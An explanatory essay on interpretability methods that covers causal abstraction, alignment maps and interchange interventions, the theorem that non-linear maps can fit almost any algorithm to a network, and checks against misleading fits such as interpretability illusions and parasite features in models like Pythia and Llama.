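Two descriptions may also seem to conflict because each is right about different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues encountered this problem in the version of GPT-2 that they had trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the total remained. Between these layers, every causal model was only partly accurate except the trivial one, which computes the whole sum in one step. They point out that if 70 per cent of swaps succeed, it is hard to know whether a causal model is mostly right or completely misleading.

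They propose a combined causal model, which assigns each input to one of several simpler models and uses only that model's intermediate variables. A combined model might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and compute the total in one step when X is larger. They score a combined model on its faithfulness, measured by IIA, and on its strength, which is the share of inputs it assigns to models other than the trivial one. To build one, they set a minimum IIA, find a large set of inputs for each simple model on which it reaches that minimum, and assign the largest of these sets to its model. They then repeat the process on the remaining inputs.

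In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions such as NOT (X AND NOT Y), with 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required perfect IIA, no single causal model in the comparisons they highlight covered more than about half of the inputs, but two combinations of models covered 75 and 88 per cent. Combining models made no difference when the researchers required only 80 per cent IIA, because single models already covered every input.

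We should expect some improvement, since a combination has more ways to fit. The procedure also assigns each input to a model based on which swaps worked, and it tests swaps only between inputs assigned to the same model. We can't tell from the resulting list which model applies to a new input unless we also have a rule such as "X is at most 3".

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also supports the idea that a network may need several models. A circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful to the other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested. A combined model could then be more accurate than a single circuit for the whole task. It would not help with the XOR network, where both algorithms had perfect IIA on every input.

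## Whether any graph can be fitted to any network

The searches in tiny networks matched each variable of an algorithm to particular neurons. Researchers who study larger networks usually recode the activations first, as distributed alignment search does with a rotation. If they can use any recoding that loses no information, almost any algorithm that gives the right outputs can be fitted to almost any network that does the task.

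### Rocks and walls

Philosophers met this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. One early answer was that the object's states must map to the computation's states so that the steps match. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, by this standard, every ordinary object carries out every computation of a simple kind. In 1992 John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's steps.

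A single run of the paired circuit shows that this standard is easy to meet. On the input (1,1,0,1), B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, and then C is 0. The state of a rock in the sun changes slightly every minute, so we can let its state at noon stand for the four inputs, its state at 12:01 for the values of B1 and B2, and its state at 12:02 for C = 0. The rock has then gone through the circuit's steps, but the mapping covers only one run and does not specify what would have happened on another input.

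Suppose we chalk the inputs on the rock. There are sixteen possible markings, and we can map each one to the values that B1 and B2 should have. This mapping is right for every input, but only because we compared the inputs ourselves when we wrote the mapping.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a reply that David Chalmers gave in 1996. Chalmers treats the state of a computation as a list of components, such as the separate values of B1 and B2. An object carries out the computation only if it has suitable parts for these components and the causal relations among those parts match the rules of the computation. The chalked rock fails because no part of it affects another as B1 affects C. Geiger and colleagues find this reply highly suggestive and propose causal abstraction as a more exact account of the matching, though they still have to say which mappings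 are admissible.

### A theorem about alignment maps

An alignment map is an invertible recoding of a network's activations. Researchers use it to give a layer new coordinates, and then assign some of these coordinates to an algorithm's variables. The coordinates are the separate parts that Chalmers asked for. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this requirement rules out very little if we can use any alignment map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

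- We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. (This is true of texts, and of digital images of a fixed size.)
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations from which the later layers would produce it, without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
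- The network does the task, so its outputs agree with the algorithm's.

If these assumptions hold, some alignment map makes the network and the algorithm agree after every interchange intervention, including recursive ones, which copy values from runs that were themselves altered. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100 per cent, as it would be for any other loop-free algorithm that computes the same function and fits into the network.

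### How the proof works

We start with a network that does the paired circuit's task on its sixteen inputs and whose hidden layer has a different pattern of activations for each input. We number the inputs from 1 to 16 and look for two new coordinates, one for B1 and one spare. On an ordinary run with input n, we let both coordinates equal n. B1's coordinate then identifies the whole input, so we can use it to determine whether A1 equals A2.

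Copying B1's coordinate from source m into base n gives the pair (m, n). If m and n differ, no ordinary run produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We work out what the paired circuit would output after the same swap, then pick an unused activation pattern from which the later layers produce that output. We do this for all 16 × 15 = 240 mixed pairs, using a different pattern each time so that the map stays invertible.

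To fit the rewired circuit, in which B1 compares A1 with A3, we leave the sixteen ordinary pairs unchanged. The two circuits require different outputs for 128 of the 240 mixed pairs, so we choose new activations for those. The network's weights stay the same.

The general proof handles infinitely many inputs in the same way. There are more real numbers than inputs, so we can give each activation pattern that arises its own number in every coordinate. We also never run out of unused patterns, because if one pattern makes an output the clear winner, so do all the patterns close enough to it, and there are more of those than we need. The proof proceeds layer by layer, with the spare neurons carrying a full record of earlier variables forward.

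### When the theorem does not apply

The second assumption explains why the same trick fails on the thirteen-neuron network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. The rewired B1 depends on a difference between inputs that the network's first hidden layer discards, and no alignment map can recover that difference. The trick fails on the paired circuit for a further reason, because B1 and B2 take all four combinations of values on real inputs, which leaves no unused combinations to assign.

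ReLU neurons can discard information in this way because they turn every negative number into 0. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely loses no information if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they trained. A real computer stores each activation with a limited number of digits, so the proof describes an idealised network, though one with many unused states.

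This finding also weakens the earlier conclusion that a network trained on hierarchical equality passes forward only the results of its comparisons. In the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained, the hidden activations still seemed to contain the identity of the first object. The earlier evidence therefore shows only that a rotation could not isolate the objects.

### Fitting algorithms to trained and untrained networks

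A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps by training. They began with hierarchical equality, where each object was a list of four numbers. Their network had three layers and got more than 99 per cent of the answers right. They tested three algorithms:

- one makes both comparisons and then compares the results, as the paired circuit does;
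- one makes only the first comparison, and does the rest in a single step;
- one copies the first object, and does everything else in a single step.

The experiments used three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks the best neurons for each variable. The linear map is essentially the rotation used in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is an invertible neural network.

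The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, IIA for the first two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which might be a clue to where the network uses the comparisons. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

The third algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, roughly chance on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to find the alignment, since the information about the first object seemed to be in the network. The map also has more to do for this algorithm. After a swap, the first object from the source has to be compared with the second object from the base, and the network never processed those two together. For the other two algorithms, the map only has to combine the results of comparisons.

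They then repeated the test on untrained networks with random weights. With the most complex map, the best of five attempts at fitting the first algorithm reached an IIA over 80 per cent. Simpler maps reached high scores only as training progressed.

The second task was about John and Mary. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second of the two people introduced. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but the non-linear map gave a perfect fit to untrained models of every size. For the two smallest models, the fit was worse after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models' activations become so similar to one another that the map cannot easily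 separate them.

The largest model started to master the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect at every tested step, including before training began. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

The theorem assumes that the network does the task, but these results show that a fit can look perfect even when the network doesn't. The network still gives its own wrong answers when the base and source are the same, but a random sample would include very few such pairs. For all other pairs, the swap creates a new state, which the map can send to one that produces the right answer.

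### What this does to the claim about structure

The argument for a structure beyond the function relied on interventions, which distinguish the paired circuit from the rewired one. But if we may choose any alignment map, both circuits can pass every interchange intervention on the same network. Passing the test then depends almost entirely on the function, which we already knew.

This goes further than the finding by Méloux's team that small networks have several descriptions. Their candidate descriptions were many but limited in number, whereas here we could write down any loop-free algorithm for the task and expect it to fit a large enough network.

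The theorem does not affect the network's own causal model, in which the variables are neurons. Two networks with the same function and different weights are still different devices. But the theorem casts doubt on the further claim that only one of them works like the paired circuit.

Geiger and colleagues point out that the rules for mappings also affect claims about representation. On the view they discuss, what a part of a system represents depends on its causal role, which we identify partly through the algorithm. If the rules are too lax, we may conclude that the system represents far too many things.

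### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response is to go back to linear maps. A rotation can't encode a long list of special cases, so the trick in the proof doesn't work with one. But to justify this restriction, we need a reason to think that the network's variables lie along straight directions, beyond the fact that our method works better if they do.

One reason to prefer linear maps is that each neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can immediately read a variable that lies along a direction in that layer. A variable encoded along a complicated curve would take several more layers to extract, so it seems odd to say that the network has already computed it. This doesn't prove that networks never encode variables nonlinearly.

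Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is not encoded linearly, such as days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle is not a serious problem for rotations, because a rotation can isolate the plane it lies in. They also cite Olah and Jermyn, who count a feature as linear if it behaves properly under addition and scaling, even if it has several dimensions. Findings that some recurrent networks store sequences in a fundamentally non-linear way are harder to accommodate.

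A second difficulty is that we can't use these tests to find out how networks store information if the tests already depend on an assumption about it. We could compare the results of different kinds of map. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy, while the complex map's IIA was high regardless. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. Even the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

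Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can itself learn the property it is meant to detect. Some proposed limiting how much a probe could memorise, and others proposed reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy, but they never agreed on a solution. For causal abstraction, Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is good reason to expect linear variables, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

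### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is a lookup table, and we can fill in its entries only if we already know what the algorithm would do in each case. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. A map that we learn from some inputs and test on others can't rely on such a table.

This requirement does exclude some of the fits. In another experiment with sentences about two people, Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. The map failed to generalise to the new names, where IIA was low. Testing only on new sentences with the old names would have missed this failure.

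But the main results also came from held-out examples, and the maps did well on those. Sutter and colleagues leave it open why. One possible reason is that a map can learn a general rule instead of a table. In the network whose hidden layer only copies the four inputs, we can recode the first two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, as

e = [h1 = h2] and h2,

which loses no information, since we can recover h1 from e and h2. Swapping e has the same effect as swapping B1 in the paired circuit, on every input. The rule is short and has no exceptions, but the comparison takes place in our recoding.

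Good performance on new inputs rules out memorising, but the map could still be performing the computation attributed to the network. A harder test would check whether the map can predict something that we did not build into it. Huang and colleagues came closer to this by using a known mechanism to predict which unfamiliar questions a language model would get right.

### Accepting the fit as a recipe for control

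We could also accept the strange fits and claim less for them. On the broadly interventionist view that Geiger and colleagues take, an explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different and give us some control, at least in principle. An alignment map with perfect IIA does some of this, because we can use it to find which activations to set if we want the network to respond as the algorithm would.

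For the circuit M*, where B2 is [D1 = D2], this is fairly persuasive. A single rule gives the operation that corresponds to each intervention on B1 or B2. The map in the proof also gives these operations, but we have to work out every result beforehand and then look for activations that produce it. That requires complete information about both the network and the algorithm. We can then control the network, but the algorithm has not helped us predict anything.

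The untrained language models show the limits of this response more clearly. With the right map, we can make such a model output the same name as the algorithm. Without intervention, the model can't do the task at all, so the algorithm doesn't explain any ability the model has. This may be enough for someone who only wants to steer a network, but an engineer who wants to predict how it will behave without intervention needs an algorithm that also describes its ordinary runs.

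### Dormant pathways

Even a linear map can control a network in a way that has little to do with how the network normally works. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap works by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a network takes an input of −1 or 1 and has three hidden neurons, h1, h2 and h3. Both h1 and h2 copy the input, and h3 is always 0. The output is h1 + 2h3, so it doesn't depend on h2 and always equals the input.

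Suppose we look for the input along the direction halfway between h2 and h3, and copy the activity along it from a source into a base.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, input −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Source, input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base after the swap | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output changes exactly as it would if this direction carried the input. The reverse swap also works, giving an output of −1. But the network actually computes its output through h1, which we did not change. The swap took a difference in h2, which has no effect on the output, and turned it into activity in h3, which is inactive on every ordinary input.

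Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that such cases may result from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and are not necessarily a flaw in the method. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They argued that a genuine representation can have a component that later layers ignore. For example, if h1 and h2 always carry the same value and the output reads only h1, the natural direction for that value includes both neurons. Swapping along it also changes h2, which doesn't affect the output, but nothing is wrong with the result. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's team also argued that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

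The reply shows that we can't reject a swap just because it affects something the network ignores. In the table, though, h3 is more suspicious because it takes a value that no ordinary input produces. We can check for this by comparing the activations after a swap with those from ordinary runs.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that this check could miss. It needs only two directions in a network's activations. One separates inputs with a certain property from inputs without it, and moving along the other changes the output predictably. A linear map can connect the two directions even if the network never uses the first to control the second.

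If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, swapping one coordinate of a linear map gives

h = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w,

where r is the direction the swap reads from and w is the direction it writes to. For a rotation, r and w have to be the same. For other invertible linear maps they can differ, as long as r · w = 1.

Suppose one coordinate of a language model records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A second coordinate controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the verb is plural if this coordinate is positive. Both nouns are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). Let r be (1, 0), which reads only gender, and let w be (1, 1). If we copy from "woman" into "man", the difference along r is 2, so the new activations are

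(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1),

and the verb becomes plural. Copying from "man" into "woman" gives (−1, −3), and the verb stays singular. An algorithm in which women take plural verbs passes both tests, although the model has no such rule.

A rotation couldn't do this here, because with r and w equal, the swap can raise the second coordinate by at most 1, which only brings it to 0. If the two genders were at −3 and 3, some rotations would succeed. Sutter and colleagues prove general results for both invertible linear maps and rotations. The result for invertible linear maps requires the groups of inputs to be compact enough compared with the distance between them. The result for rotations also requires that distance to be large compared with the range of activity along the direction that controls the output.

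They looked for this false rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. This had a strong effect, more consistent than that of a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did about equally well, so rotations may be finding parasites there too.

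This example is easy to dismiss because the proposed algorithm fails even when the base and the source are the same. The model then runs as usual and gives "woman" a singular verb.

### Does Llama carry the one?

The second experiment is more worrying because many people learned the proposed algorithm at school. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. It could add the ones and tens digits separately and use a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find such a variable with rotations. When Sutter and colleagues added the two-coordinate linear map, these swaps worked with high accuracy, most reliably in layer 20.

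As a first check, they used the same method to train maps that make the carry change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Each map worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Nobody thinks that Llama has a variable that adds 3 to the answer whenever the ones digits sum to more than 9, so success with 10 is poor evidence that it has a variable that adds 10.

They also removed the two coordinates from layer 20. Accuracy on ordinary sums was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the intact model and about the same when they removed two random coordinates. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the coordinates are unused. But the same model got most sums wrong without the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found.

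Finally, they moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, each sentence already lay in the region that produced its own verb form, so the direction that separated singular from plural sentences could also be the one that changed the output.

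Sutter and colleagues propose these checks as a remedy, along with more careful interpretation of high scores. They don't recommend giving up expressive maps, because some variables may need them. They don't define exactly when two directions are causally unrelated, but they suggest that this holds if the directions concern unconnected concepts, such as gender and verb number in English, or if moving along one doesn't alter how the other affects the output. The first criterion relies on our view of what a competent model should connect. This is reasonable for grammar but would be risky for a network that solves a problem in a way nobody has thought of.

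We can avoid much of this difficulty by training maps for algorithms we know are false. We don't need to know how the network works to notice that a map can fit an algorithm where a carry is worth 3 as easily as one where it is worth 10. Similarly, if an algorithm fits a network with random weights as well as it fits the trained one, the score is little evidence of what the network learned. A failed check doesn't show that the variable is absent, since Llama may still compute a carry and store it in a form that neither kind of map could find.
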